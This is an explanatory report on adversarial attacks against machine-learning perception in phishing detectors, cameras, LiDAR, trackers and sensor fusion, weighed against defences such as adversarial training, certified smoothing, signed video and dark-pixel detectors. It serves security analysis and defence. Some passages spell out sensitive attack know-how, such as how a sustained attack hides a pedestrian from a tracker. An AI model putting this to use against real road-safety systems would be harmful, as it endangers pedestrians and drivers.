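Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attackers who use the methods in research papers. In August 2022, they searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk on this work, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

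They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to recognise web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, then worked out what each page's designers had done.

| Technique | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
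| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the picture | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |

Some pages used more than one technique, and the remaining techniques, such as patterned backgrounds, were rarer. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Many are deliberate changes to a model's input, though blur also appears in the standard benchmarks of accidental damage. The attackers apparently found that an ordinary image fault was enough when applied to the right part of the page.

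The sample has an important bias because it includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker had computed noise that completely evaded the detector, it would have classified the page as harmless with high confidence, and the analysts would never have seen it. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

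Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can currently prove from a picture alone whether its maker used gradients or guessed well, and that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who takes a middle course, trying random changes and keeping the best. The result might look much like gradient-based noise.

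Cost is the most plausible reason for attackers to prefer simple methods, but computing the noise is probably not the obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued in a discussion that the optimisation is "not the expensive part". The expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them. The TAPDreamer patch supports this, since computing it took only six frames and a public encoder.

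Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. Most attack papers count queries instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 phishing competition, the winning team of two fooled every detector with 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because it waited to see how its rivals were doing. A contestant working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. A criminal would probably prefer the second attack, despite its higher query count, because it took fewer people and less time.

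### Why missing reports are weak evidence

Apruzzese and colleagues searched one database using two search terms and found no confirmed case of an attacker using gradient-based noise outside research. That search is now more than four years old. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on systems that detect network intruders, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it isn't an independent search.

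There is even less evidence about sensor injection. The attacks that Xiao and colleagues rated are researchers' demonstrations, and neither database search term would reliably have found a report of someone shining a laser into a camera. This evidence includes no criminal use of sensor injection, but the people who gathered it weren't looking for one.

The absence of reports would mean more if attacks were easy to recognise. Suppose that each attack on a roadside camera had a 1% chance of somebody noticing it, identifying the cause and publishing a report. The chance that 50 attacks would produce no report at all is

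0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The 1% is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect a low figure. Detectors miss pedestrians even without an attack, so an operator who found another miss would have little reason to suspect one, and a company that did suspect an attack might prefer not to disclose it.

The lack of reported attacks is therefore stronger evidence that attacks are rare in places where people routinely check the inputs. Analysts at the phishing company examine doubtful pages every day, so if crude computed noise were common there, they would probably have seen some. At the crossing, nobody would look closely unless a driver hit someone. Investigators would then check the recorded video, but if the attacker had altered the frames before they reached the recorder, it would have stored only the altered versions.

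## When an altered input changes what the system does

An attacker who alters the crossing's video may not change anything on the road. The altered picture may have to pass through a noise filter, a detector, a tracker and the software that decides whether to warn drivers. Any of these can undo the change, and some can make it worse.

### Noise that has to pass a filter

Many systems smooth a picture before the model reads it. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *FAdeML*, tested what this does to attacks on a traffic-sign classifier. Their attacker can work from three positions:

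1. After the filter, writing directly to the picture the model is about to read.
2. In front of the camera, changing the scene, so that the change has to pass through both the camera and the filter.
3. Between the camera and the filter, changing the captured picture before the system smooths it.

The filters replaced each pixel with the average of a neighbourhood of 4 to 64 pixels. Averaging mostly cancels changes that brighten one pixel and darken the next, but it preserves changes that shift neighbouring pixels in the same direction. An attacker who knows about the filter would therefore do better with broad, smooth patterns, which ordinary gradient methods don't favour.

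Khalid and colleagues tried three attacks on five pairs of traffic signs. For one pair, the goal was to make a stop sign read as a 60 km/h limit. The attacks included L-BFGS, an early method that searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the basic iterative method, which takes several small gradient-sign steps, much like projected gradient descent.

| Attack | Noise added after the filter | Noise added before the filter |
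|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Fooled the classifier on all five pairs | Failed, and suffered most from smoothing because it relies on sharp changes between pixels |
| Fast gradient sign method | Fooled the classifier on all five pairs | Failed in much the same way |
| Basic iterative method | Fooled the classifier on all five pairs | Failed, but only with fairly strong smoothing |

The filtered noise still lowered the classifier's confidence in the right answer. Stronger smoothing helped up to about 32 neighbours, after which accuracy fell because the filter also blurred the signs.

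The researchers then included the filter in the attacker's search. If F is the filter, the attacker now looks for noise that does the most damage after smoothing:

maximise L(θ, F(x + δ), y)

The resulting noise still fooled the classifier after filtering, though the classifier was slightly less confident in its wrong answer than before. A fixed filter therefore stops an attacker who doesn't know about it but only hinders one who does. This evidence comes from only one small network and five pairs of signs. The experiments also sent the same digital images through the filter for both of the last two positions, so they are weak evidence about a printed pattern at the kerb, which would also have to work when seen through a lens.

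### Noise made for one camera

A camera's image signal processor does much more than smooth an image. Phan and colleagues created perturbations that fooled one camera's processor but not others. They had no access to the workings of the commercial processors they attacked, so they trained a neural network to imitate each one and computed gradients through the imitation. Their search alternated between pushing the target camera's result towards a chosen wrong label and pulling the other cameras' results back to their original answers.

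The table compares this camera-specific attack with an ordinary one on two commercial processors, A and B, which fed the same classifier. For the processor under attack, the percentage is how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. For the other processor, it is how often the classifier made any mistake.

| Perturbation | Processor A | Processor B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, computed for A | 93.5% | 28.4% |
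| Ordinary, computed for B | 34.3% | 94.4% |
| Camera-specific, computed for A | 92.2% | 4.3% |
| Camera-specific, computed for B | 4.8% | 93.8% |

The ordinary attack, which doesn't try to spare other cameras, matters more for the crossing because an attacker there has no obvious reason to spare them. Noise computed this way for one processor still failed on the other at least about two-thirds of the time. Knowing the city's detector exactly would therefore not be enough for an attacker who had practised on the wrong camera.

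In these tests the researchers added the noise to the RAW data inside the camera, which requires very deep access. Their lens tests required less access, because they showed altered pictures on a monitor and photographed them through two different lenses, keeping everything behind the lens the same. The attack worked on the intended lens about 91% of the time and caused errors through the other about 5% of the time. A picture on a screen is still a much easier target than a street, because the attacker controls everything the camera sees.

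Image processing can also strengthen an attack. Phan and colleagues attacked a classifier designed to resist noise of up to 16 brightness levels and kept the displayed noise within that limit. Their attacks succeeded up to 58.2% of the time, compared with the 26.6% that the classifier's developers had reported for direct attacks. The camera's optics and processor, tuned to produce attractive pictures, amplified the noise beyond the limit before it reached the classifier. So a robustness score measured on the model's input array may not hold for the same model behind a real camera, and an operator who replaces the camera would need to test again.

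### From a wrong detection to a wrong action

*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025; since revised) examines what must happen for someone to get hurt after the noise survives and the detector makes a mistake. The survey covers 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, and represents each attack as a "system error propagation graph".

The graph has three kinds of node. An attack node is the point where the attacker interferes, such as false laser pulses. Error nodes are wrong beliefs inside the system, such as a detected car that isn't there. Impact nodes are physical results, such as a collision or sudden braking. Arrows connect the nodes, and each arrow carries a condition that the error must meet to travel further. Most of the conditions depend on a few properties of the error:

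- **Precision** is how well the attacker controls the error. It is low if the attacker can only cause disturbance, and high if the attacker can reliably produce a specific false result.
- **Continuity** is how reliably the attacker keeps the error going over consecutive frames. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can score medium at best.
- **Distance** is how far the error appears from the victim vehicle. A close error demands an immediate response, one at medium range will matter soon, and a far one has no direct effect.

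The graph also records whether the victim is moving, whether the false object is moving, and how large the error is compared with ordinary faults. An error normally keeps its properties as it passes from one part of the system to the next, but some parts change them. Tracking can raise an error's continuity from medium to high, and prediction can turn a medium-range error into a close one.

### A false car that cuts in

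An attack that uses false LiDAR points to make a car brake for nothing shows how the graph works. The most direct method is to make the detector report a vehicle just ahead, which the planner then treats as an obstacle. The car brakes only if the false vehicle is close, and creating a convincing object within about five metres is difficult against modern sensors and detectors. A real vehicle at that distance reflects a dense cloud of points, and the attacker can inject only a limited number over a narrow angle.

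The attacker can instead create a moving object further away. The tracker follows it from frame to frame, and the prediction module estimates where it will go next. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second may detect a false vehicle 30 metres ahead and three metres to one side. If the false vehicle seems to drift sideways towards the car's path at one metre per second, the prediction module will estimate that the two will meet in three seconds. The planner may brake immediately to avoid a collision, even though the false vehicle has never appeared at close range.

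Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this route more practical and think existing spoofing methods can meet its requirements, but they did not try it on a vehicle. The false object also has to move smoothly for many frames, which is much harder against newer LiDARs with random timing.

### Why tracking helps and hurts

Trackers are designed to tolerate detector mistakes. If the detector loses a pedestrian for a frame or two, the tracker keeps the track and estimates where the person should be. Many trackers also wait for further detections before confirming a pedestrian who has appeared in only one frame. These rules remove brief errors, but they can also make a sustained attack more effective.

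Suppose the crossing's tracker runs at 30 frames per second, drops a track after 15 missed frames in a row, and starts a new one after three detections in a row. If an attack hides the pedestrian in a share p of frames, independently of one another, the average number of frames before the tracker drops the person is

(1 − p¹⁵) / ((1 − p) · p¹⁵)

The same formula gives the average wait for a new track, with 3 in place of 15 and the detection rate in place of p.

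| Frames in which the attack hides the pedestrian | Average time before an existing track ends | Average time before a new track starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| 70% | 23 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 90% | 1.3 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 99% | 0.5 seconds | 9 hours |

When the attack succeeds on 50% of frames, it ruins the detector's score on a test set but hardly affects the system, because the tracker picks up the pedestrian almost at once and almost never loses them. At 90%, the tracker helps the attacker by discarding correct detections as noise. It still receives about three per second, but they rarely come in a row, so most people would finish crossing before it began tracking them.

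Real failures tend to cluster, so long runs of missed frames are more likely than these figures suggest. The object-removal attack by Hasan and colleagues succeeded in about 94% of frames at best. That rate would be in the dangerous range if it held on live video, but their test didn't include a tracker.

A tracker's error can also persist after the attack stops. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe attacks that shift an object's bounding box slightly in the same direction for a few frames. The tracker estimates that the object is moving that way, and its predicted track veers off course. It may then fail to match the track to the real object once the detector locates the object correctly again.

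They also tested a simpler method on a recorded driving scene. They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle", and the tracker treated it as a new object. After half a second, the tracker dropped the original track, along with the car's movement history. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the system made no prediction for the car even though it could still detect it. A crossing system that tracks pedestrians and cyclists separately could fail in a similar way, depending on how its tracker handles labels.

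Attacks on prediction must be sustained over even more consecutive frames. In earlier work that the survey describes, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame.

### Details that stop an attack

Researchers often test attacks on a detector, a tracker and a predictor combined in the laboratory. Working vehicles contain other software that can determine whether an attack succeeds. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, predicts an object's path mainly from the lanes. It uses a neural predictor, the type attackers have fooled, only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It also smooths each object's path, and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. One published attack makes a parked car seem about to pull out, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo wouldn't predict a path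 for the parked car.

Some errors are dangerous only in particular situations. A false obstacle straight ahead will stop a car almost anywhere, but a delay in detection matters only if another vehicle is on a collision course. Misreading a stop sign is harmless if the car has a map that shows the junction.

Other details spread an error further than its designer intended. A vehicle uses its estimated position to place everything it detects on a map, so a false position also shifts every other road user. In a simulated example, a position error of less than a metre led the prediction module to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, although the detector and tracker were working correctly.

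These demonstrations, which used recorded data, show that such failures are possible but don't measure how often they happen. Similarly, a graph can identify the step where an attack is likely to fail, but it doesn't give the probability. Two experts drew each graph by hand, and 15 security researchers then checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each aspect of accuracy, but only 53% were satisfied with how they represent uncertainty.

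### Feedback that corrects the wrong thing

A control system with feedback measures the result of its actions and corrects any difference from the intended result. Xiao and colleagues found that this makes such systems resistant to some false signals. Drone flight controllers, for example, ignore most of the rapid oscillations that sound can induce in a gyroscope, because the aircraft can't respond that quickly. Feedback also makes sensor readings partly predictable, so if a drone is commanded to turn left and its gyroscope reports a turn to the right, the software can raise an alarm.

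The same correction becomes harmful when the attacker controls the measurement. A camera stabiliser that receives false motion readings shakes the camera by moving to cancel a shake that isn't happening. Automatic exposure, another feedback system, similarly helped the GhostImage attack by fading the real stop sign. Small errors can also build up. A system finds its heading by adding up a gyroscope's readings of the rate of turn, so a constant error of one degree per second becomes 60 degrees after a minute.

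### When several sensors disagree

Sensor fusion should stop an attack that affects only one sensor. If false laser pulses hide a pedestrian from a car's LiDAR, the camera may still detect the person. Combining different models of the same type of sensor can also help. Different models of motion sensor, for example, usually resonate at different pitches.

The protection depends on how the system settles disagreements. Many systems give each sensor a weight based on its estimated uncertainty σ, with less certain sensors counting for less:

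weight of sensor i = (1/σᵢ²) / (sum of 1/σ² over all sensors)

Suppose a car estimates its position by combining satellite navigation, with an uncertainty of one metre, and LiDAR, with an uncertainty of ten centimetres. Satellite navigation then has a weight of about 1% in the estimate, and a false reading ten metres off moves the estimate by ten centimetres. If the car enters a stretch of road with few landmarks and the LiDAR's uncertainty rises to two metres, the weight of satellite navigation increases to 80%, and the same false reading moves the estimate by eight metres.

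Real systems add checks that reject sudden jumps, so attackers start with small errors and let them grow. Xiao and colleagues describe an attack that worked this way against a system combining satellite navigation, LiDAR and motion sensors. The attacker did not have to touch the LiDAR or motion sensors, but had to wait until the system was uncertain about them to take over its estimate.

Attackers can also affect two sensors at once. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an object whose shape hides it from both camera and LiDAR. Another attack alters only the LiDAR data, but places the false points where that data will determine the combined result.

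Learned perception also resists some attacks and is vulnerable to others. Spoken commands injected by ultrasound often fail a smart speaker's check of the user's voice. But some attacks combine two changes that are harmless separately. In one, a printed patch fools the detector only when sound waves disturb the camera's stabiliser and blur the patch, so testing the patch alone would not reveal the problem.

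### Planning an attack over several steps

Most attack research is about finding one altered input that causes one wrong output. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) instead describes how an attacker can plan a series of attempts against a system as it moves between states. In its example, the system is a car that can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, slowing down, overtaking or parking, and the attacker wants the car to stop as soon as possible.

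In each state s, the attacker picks an action a for the car to take and tries to fool the models that the car is using at that moment. The attempt works with probability α. If it fails, the car does whatever it would have done anyway. The chance that the car moves to a new state s′ is therefore

α · [1 if a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) · (chance of moving to s′ without an attack)

This makes the attack a Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which each choice affects which choices come next. The solution is a policy that gives the attacker's best attempt in every state.

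The attacker's best choice in one state can depend on the system's weaknesses in another. Suppose the attacker can make the car slow down with probability 0.6 or start parking with probability 0.4. The chance of then making it stop is 0.2 if it is slowing down and 0.8 if it is parking. If the attacker gets only one try at each step, slowing the car first succeeds 12% of the time and parking it first succeeds 32%. The attacker should therefore try to make the car park first, even though that step is harder, but someone who tested only the models used for lane keeping would conclude the opposite.

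The effect of a false obstacle also depends on how the car is designed to drive. A cautious car slows down and perhaps stops, but one designed to keep moving drives around the obstacle, so the attack fails even though the system detected something that wasn't there. To stop that car, the attacker would have to make every lane look blocked.

Choi and colleagues present this as work in progress. They assume that the attacker knows all the car's states and the chance of success in each, and that a failed attempt has no side effects. In practice, a failed attempt might trigger an alarm or cause an unplanned error. They tested the method only on small example configurations, so the results aren't yet evidence that anyone could steer a real vehicle this way. The work does give a reason to doubt conclusions drawn from attacks that failed after one step.

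At the crossing, the important states would be idle, tracking a pedestrian and sending a warning. The tracking figures suggest that an attacker who wants to prevent a warning should start while the system is idle, because an attack with a high success rate can keep a track from starting for far longer than it would take to end one.

### Harmless, or not yet aimed at the whole system

Only four of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues had been tested under sensor fusion.

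On one reading, redundancy makes most demonstrated attacks harmless. A typical demonstration fools one sensor, often in single frames, and shows an effect only on the detector's output. A vehicle with a second sensor, a tracker and a cautious planner has several chances to recover, and the attacker has to defeat all of them at the right distance and moment. Apollo would probably ignore the parked-car attack, which supports this view.

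Alternatively, most attacks may not yet have been aimed at the whole system. Researchers who targeted fusion got past it by waiting for one sensor to dominate or by fooling two at once. Khan, Islam and Hasan found a similar gap in their review of 48 studies. Forty-one covered attacks on the input and only six covered attacks on fusion, with some studies counted in more than one group. Sixteen papers proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they had demonstrated.

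The evidence better supports the second reading as a description of the research, but it doesn't show that the untested attacks are dangerous. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack on fusion that works than one that fails, so the published successes don't show how often fusion withstands attack. The effect of the other 55 attacks on a system with fusion is unknown. The road test in which Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a moving car's LiDAR comes close to a harmful result, but a person was driving, and a camera might have detected the pedestrian.

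Some systems have few of these safeguards. Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude vehicles in which a single learned model turns sensor data directly into driving commands, with no separate tracker or planner to catch a mistake. The robot models that Lu and colleagues disabled with a computed patch are closer to that design. The crossing has a tracker but relies on one camera, so an attacker who keeps a pedestrian out of the video the whole time they are crossing has no second sensor to fool.

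## Which defences protect which entry points

The city could train a more robust detector, sign the camera's video, shield the camera or add a second sensor at the crossing. Engineers usually start with the model if they worry about worst-case noise, the sensor if they worry about interference, and the cables and software if they worry about an intruder. Those who expect only accidental faults add checksums and spare capacity. Each of these defences leaves some of the five entry points open.

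### Training on the attacker's noise

Adversarial training is the standard way to harden a model. It puts the developer's half of the problem that Mądry and colleagues wrote down into practice. For each small batch of training images, the developer's software does the following:

1. It runs projected gradient descent to find the most damaging noise within the budget.
2. It adds the noise to the images but keeps their correct labels.
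3. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.
4. It moves to the next batch and computes new noise, because the model has changed.

With ten gradient steps per batch, the search increases the number of passes through the network from one in ordinary training to about eleven. It also makes the network less accurate on clean images, so at the crossing the network could miss more pedestrians even when nobody is attacking.

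Every attack on the input changes the array the model receives, so adversarial training can help at all five entry points. But it only prepares the model for changes like those in training. An attacker who knows about the defence can compute new noise against the hardened model, and this still succeeds on about a quarter of images against the best CIFAR-10 model. The attacker can also exceed the limit on the size of changes used in training, for example by pasting a piece of empty road over a pedestrian.

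For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to the workings of deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that no known defence guaranteed protection against the most likely attacks. Like Gilmer and colleagues, they objected that real attackers seldom have to keep their noise within a small budget. Robust accuracy has improved since 2020, but researchers still measure it within such a budget, so the objection still applies.

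### A guarantee with a radius

A model that withstands today's attacks may fail against a better attack. Randomised smoothing rules this out for changes below a certain size. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common label.

Each noise value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that receive the most common label, and pB the share that receive the runner-up. An attacker who changes the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the shares can change. At worst, the leading share falls to

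Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and the runner-up's share rises to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Φ(z) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The most common label stays the same until the two shares are equal, which can't happen within the distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

This is the certified radius, measured in the L2 norm. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no larger radius holds for every model with the same shares. The worst case is a flat decision boundary, so with two labels the formula gives the same distance as Ford and colleagues' half-space calculation.

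Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Noise of 8/255 on every value of a 224-by-224 colour image has a length of

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

which is 19 times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover it. An attacker limited to 0.64 could change every value by less than half a brightness level, or about 417 of the 150,528 values by eight levels.

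A more confident model wouldn't close the gap. If all of 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, the developer could be 99.9% sure that pA was at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. Reaching 12.2 with the same level of agreement would take a σ of about 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from black to white and too much noise for any detector to find a pedestrian.

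Processing the many copies also takes time. At Turkcan's 30 milliseconds per frame, a system that processed 1,000 copies one after another would need 30 seconds per frame, though more computing power can shorten the delay. The certificate is mathematically sound, but an attacker only has to make a change larger than the radius to fall outside its guarantee.

### Checksums and secret keys

Networks already check data for accidental damage. A simple checksum adds up the numbers in a packet and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. For the values 120, 45 and 200, the total is 365 and the checksum is 109. If interference turns the 45 into 61, the receiver calculates 125, detects the mismatch and requests the packet again.

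An attacker who changes the 45 to 61 can also write 125 in the checksum field. Real checksums use better formulas, but these are public, so anyone can recompute the result. Retransmission is similarly weak, because an attacker who blocks a packet can also block the replacement.

A message authentication code fixes the checksum's weakness by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so only somebody with the key can produce the right code for an altered packet. Encryption hides the video from eavesdroppers, and modern network protocols combine it with a message authentication code. Device authentication confirms that the equipment at the other end holds the camera's key, which stops an attacker from replacing the camera with another device.

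These measures protect the network link well against altered frames. They don't stop an attacker from delaying or blocking the stream, and they don't help if the attacker controls the camera or the roadside computer, because both devices hold the keys.

### What signed video proves

Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a private key can make one. ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) describes how a security camera can sign its own video. ONVIF is an industry body that writes open standards for networked security equipment, and version 26.06 of the specification dates from June. For each group of frames that begins with a keyframe, the camera works as follows:

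1. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of encoded video. Any change to the piece produces a different hash.
2. It combines each hash with that of the keyframe, which ties the frames in the group together.
3. It adds the hash of the previous group's keyframe, which fixes the order of the groups.
4. It signs the result in secure hardware and puts the signature in a part of the stream that video decoders ignore.

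The camera records H(H(I), H(F)), where H is the hash function, I is the keyframe and F is a later frame. An attacker who edits F changes this value and can't produce a matching signature.

The receiver repeats the calculation and reports the video as authentic, authentic with missing pieces, unsigned, or not authentic. It can confirm the pieces that arrived even if the network lost others. But the specification allows a low-bitrate mode that leaves out the individual hashes, and in that mode one missing piece makes the whole group fail. On the earlier example link, which loses one packet in a thousand, about four groups in five would fail even without an attack.

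An attacker who knows about the signatures can delete them, so the receiver must refuse unsigned video. The attacker can also drop whole pieces of the video, which looks the same as packet loss. If the attacker replays an old recording, its signatures are still valid, so the receiver also has to compare the signed time with its own clock.

Signing is also slow for a live warning system. The camera normally signs a group of frames when the next group begins. With a keyframe every two seconds, the first frame of a group waits at least that long for its signature, while the crossing sends safety messages every 100 milliseconds. The camera can sign parts of a group more often, but ONVIF's FAQ, *Media Signing Add-on*, describes a media player checking the signatures later. At the crossing, a signature would be most useful after a collision, when investigators could use it to tell whether anyone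 had edited the video after it left the camera.

Products are still at an early stage. On August 26, ONVIF (2026) announced a release candidate of the add-on, and it expects the final version at the end of the year. In June 2025, it began working with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a broader standard for recording where media came from (Security Today, *ONVIF, C2PA Announce Collaboration to Strengthen Trust in Digital Video*, 2025). Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2026), dated January 5, supports live video. In a prototype for live streams, the signing data added 0.56% to the bandwidth, compared with about 5% for an earlier method (Unified Streaming, *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party*, 2026).

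### Signed as genuine

Like any signature, ONVIF's can only reveal changes made after signing. According to the specification, it shows that nobody has altered the video since the camera transmitted it. The camera hashes encoded frames, so the signature is still valid if the picture contains a ghost or a coloured band, or if an attacker replaced a frame on its way to the encoder. The add-on's question page says that signing proves the video is unaltered "since it left the camera sensor", which is more than the specification provides.

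A Nikon camera showed the same limit in 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how a photographer used a flaw in one of the camera's shooting modes to make it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The cryptography worked correctly, even though the camera had never taken the picture. Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued for the feature, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

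Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds a depth check that tells a real three-dimensional subject from a picture on a screen, which extends protection to one kind of false scene. As of December 2026, the depth check works only for still images, so it couldn't protect the crossing's video.

### Shielding and unpredictable timing

Protection against a false signal at the sensor has to begin before the data is signed. Metal enclosures and shielded cables weaken radio waves before they reach the circuits. If a shield cuts the signal's power to a hundredth, the attacker needs a hundred times the power or, in open space, has to come ten times closer. This makes an attack harder but not impossible. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* that earlier experiments succeeded against equipment that had shielding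 and met the standards for accidental interference. A shield also has to leave an opening for the lens, so it doesn't stop attacks that use light.

Random timing makes a false signal harder to control. Aliasing produces a steady false wave only if the converter samples at regular intervals. If the intervals vary unpredictably, each sample measures the tone at an unpredictable point in its cycle, and the false wave becomes noise. The random pulse timing of newer LiDARs has a similar effect.

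An attacker who knows about random timing can give up on creating a particular false reading and overwhelm the sensor instead, as in the rapid-pulse attack on LiDAR. Random timing is therefore better at preventing false objects than missed ones, and missing a pedestrian is the more serious error at the crossing.

### An alarm made of dark pixels

Many image sensors have a strip of pixels under an opaque cover. Cameras use their readings to work out how black should look. Zhang, Yang and colleagues' detector, published in September 2026, also uses these readings to detect radio interference in the circuits, which can change them even though light from the scene can't.

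For each frame, the detector calculates the standard deviation of the dark pixels' values and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. In the tests, the standard deviation averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 with one. The researchers set the threshold so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally common. On four sensor models, that equal error rate ranged from 0.9% to 4.2%. The check took 0.000135 seconds per frame on a small, inexpensive computer. A neural network made almost no errors but took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, too long for video at 30 frames per second.

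The main sensor had an error rate of 2.7%. At 30 frames per second, this would give about 49 false alarms a minute, so the system would have to wait for several suspicious frames before reacting. The researchers calculate that an attacker has almost no chance of escaping detection for a full second:

0.027³⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴⁸

This assumes that each frame is an independent test. It probably isn't, because a signal too weak to trigger the alarm in one frame is likely to be too weak in the next.

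The experiments also leave some doubt about how well the detector would work in real cameras. Manufacturers rarely give users access to the dark pixels, so Zhang and colleagues imitated them by covering ordinary ones. They would need the manufacturers' help to install the detector in a product, although two unnamed companies told them it was feasible. The transmitter was never more than 20 centimetres away, and the researchers varied its settings but did not try to design an attack that avoided the dark pixels.

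An attacker who knows about the detector can reduce the power, but this also weakens the effect on the picture, and the detector still picked up signals that produced barely visible bands. Switching from radio waves to a projector or laser looks better for the attacker, since covered pixels don't respond to light. An alarm also doesn't restore the picture, and if an attacker only wants to disable the crossing, setting off the alarm continually may be enough.

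### Recognising an imitation camera

Software can look for signs that video comes from a program instead of a physical camera. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, December 2025) describes such a check for identity verification in a web browser. The researchers work for Verigram, which sells identity checks.

The check sends the camera requests to change its picture size and frame rate, sometimes to unusual values, then records the settings the camera reports, the settings it actually used and how long each change took. A physical camera has to reconfigure its hardware. In one pair of sessions, four of six changes took the real camera more than 50 times as long as the imitation. A model trained on these measurements then accepts or rejects the session.

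Kurmankhojayev and colleagues used 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and tested the model on a fifth of the data. The model quickly became unusable as they made it stricter.

| Attacks that get through | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks. The most lenient setting stops 90 of them but also rejects about 1,445 genuine users, who make up about 94% of all rejections. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe this setting as balanced, but it is too inaccurate to be the only check. A rejection could still be a useful reason to ask for a second check.

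Even these figures may be optimistic. Of the 234 sessions on Linux computers, 225 were attacks, so the model might have done well there partly by learning how cameras behave on Linux. However, the researchers say the same models did better with a larger dataset.

The bigger weakness is that the measurements come from a device the attacker controls. In about three-quarters of the attack sessions, the imitation camera's name was hidden or missing, so the researchers didn't use names. An attacker could also falsify the response times and settings. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues expect this to take more effort than it is worth, but they didn't test it. Their check also doesn't cover an attacker who leaves the real camera in place and overwrites its pictures.

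That last gap matters at the crossing, where a device on the camera cable could pass the computer's requests to the real camera and alter only the pictures, so the computer would measure genuine response times.

### Comparing frames and comparing sensors

Consistency checks test for contradictions and can be used without knowing the attacker's entry point. Evtimov and colleagues found that printed patterns rarely fool a model consistently on video. The output is close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others, so they suggest treating this flicker as a possible sign of an attack. At the crossing, a pedestrian who vanishes and reappears in the model's output several times a second would be suspicious, though small or half-hidden people can cause the same flicker.

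Temporal checks are weakest against an attacker in the data path. Replayed footage is as steady as the original, and a good noise pattern can produce a wrong answer that stays the same from frame to frame. An attack that Zhang, Luo and colleagues would rate high for continuity leaves no flicker to detect. If the pedestrian is missing from the output in every frame, the frames don't contradict each other.

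A second sensor can contradict the first, but the system then has to choose which reading to use. Suppose the city adds a radar, and each sensor misses 2% of pedestrians and reports one during 1% of empty periods, with independent errors.

| Rule for sending a warning | Missed pedestrians | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects someone | 2% | 1% |
| Either sensor detects someone | 0.04% | 1.99% |
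| Both sensors detect someone | 3.96% | 0.01% |

If either of a crossing's two sensors can trigger a warning, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a false alarm. If both must agree, hiding a pedestrian becomes the easier attack. The crossing should probably warn drivers when either sensor detects someone, because a missed person is worse than an unnecessary warning. Too many false warnings could still lead drivers to ignore the system, which an attacker might also exploit.

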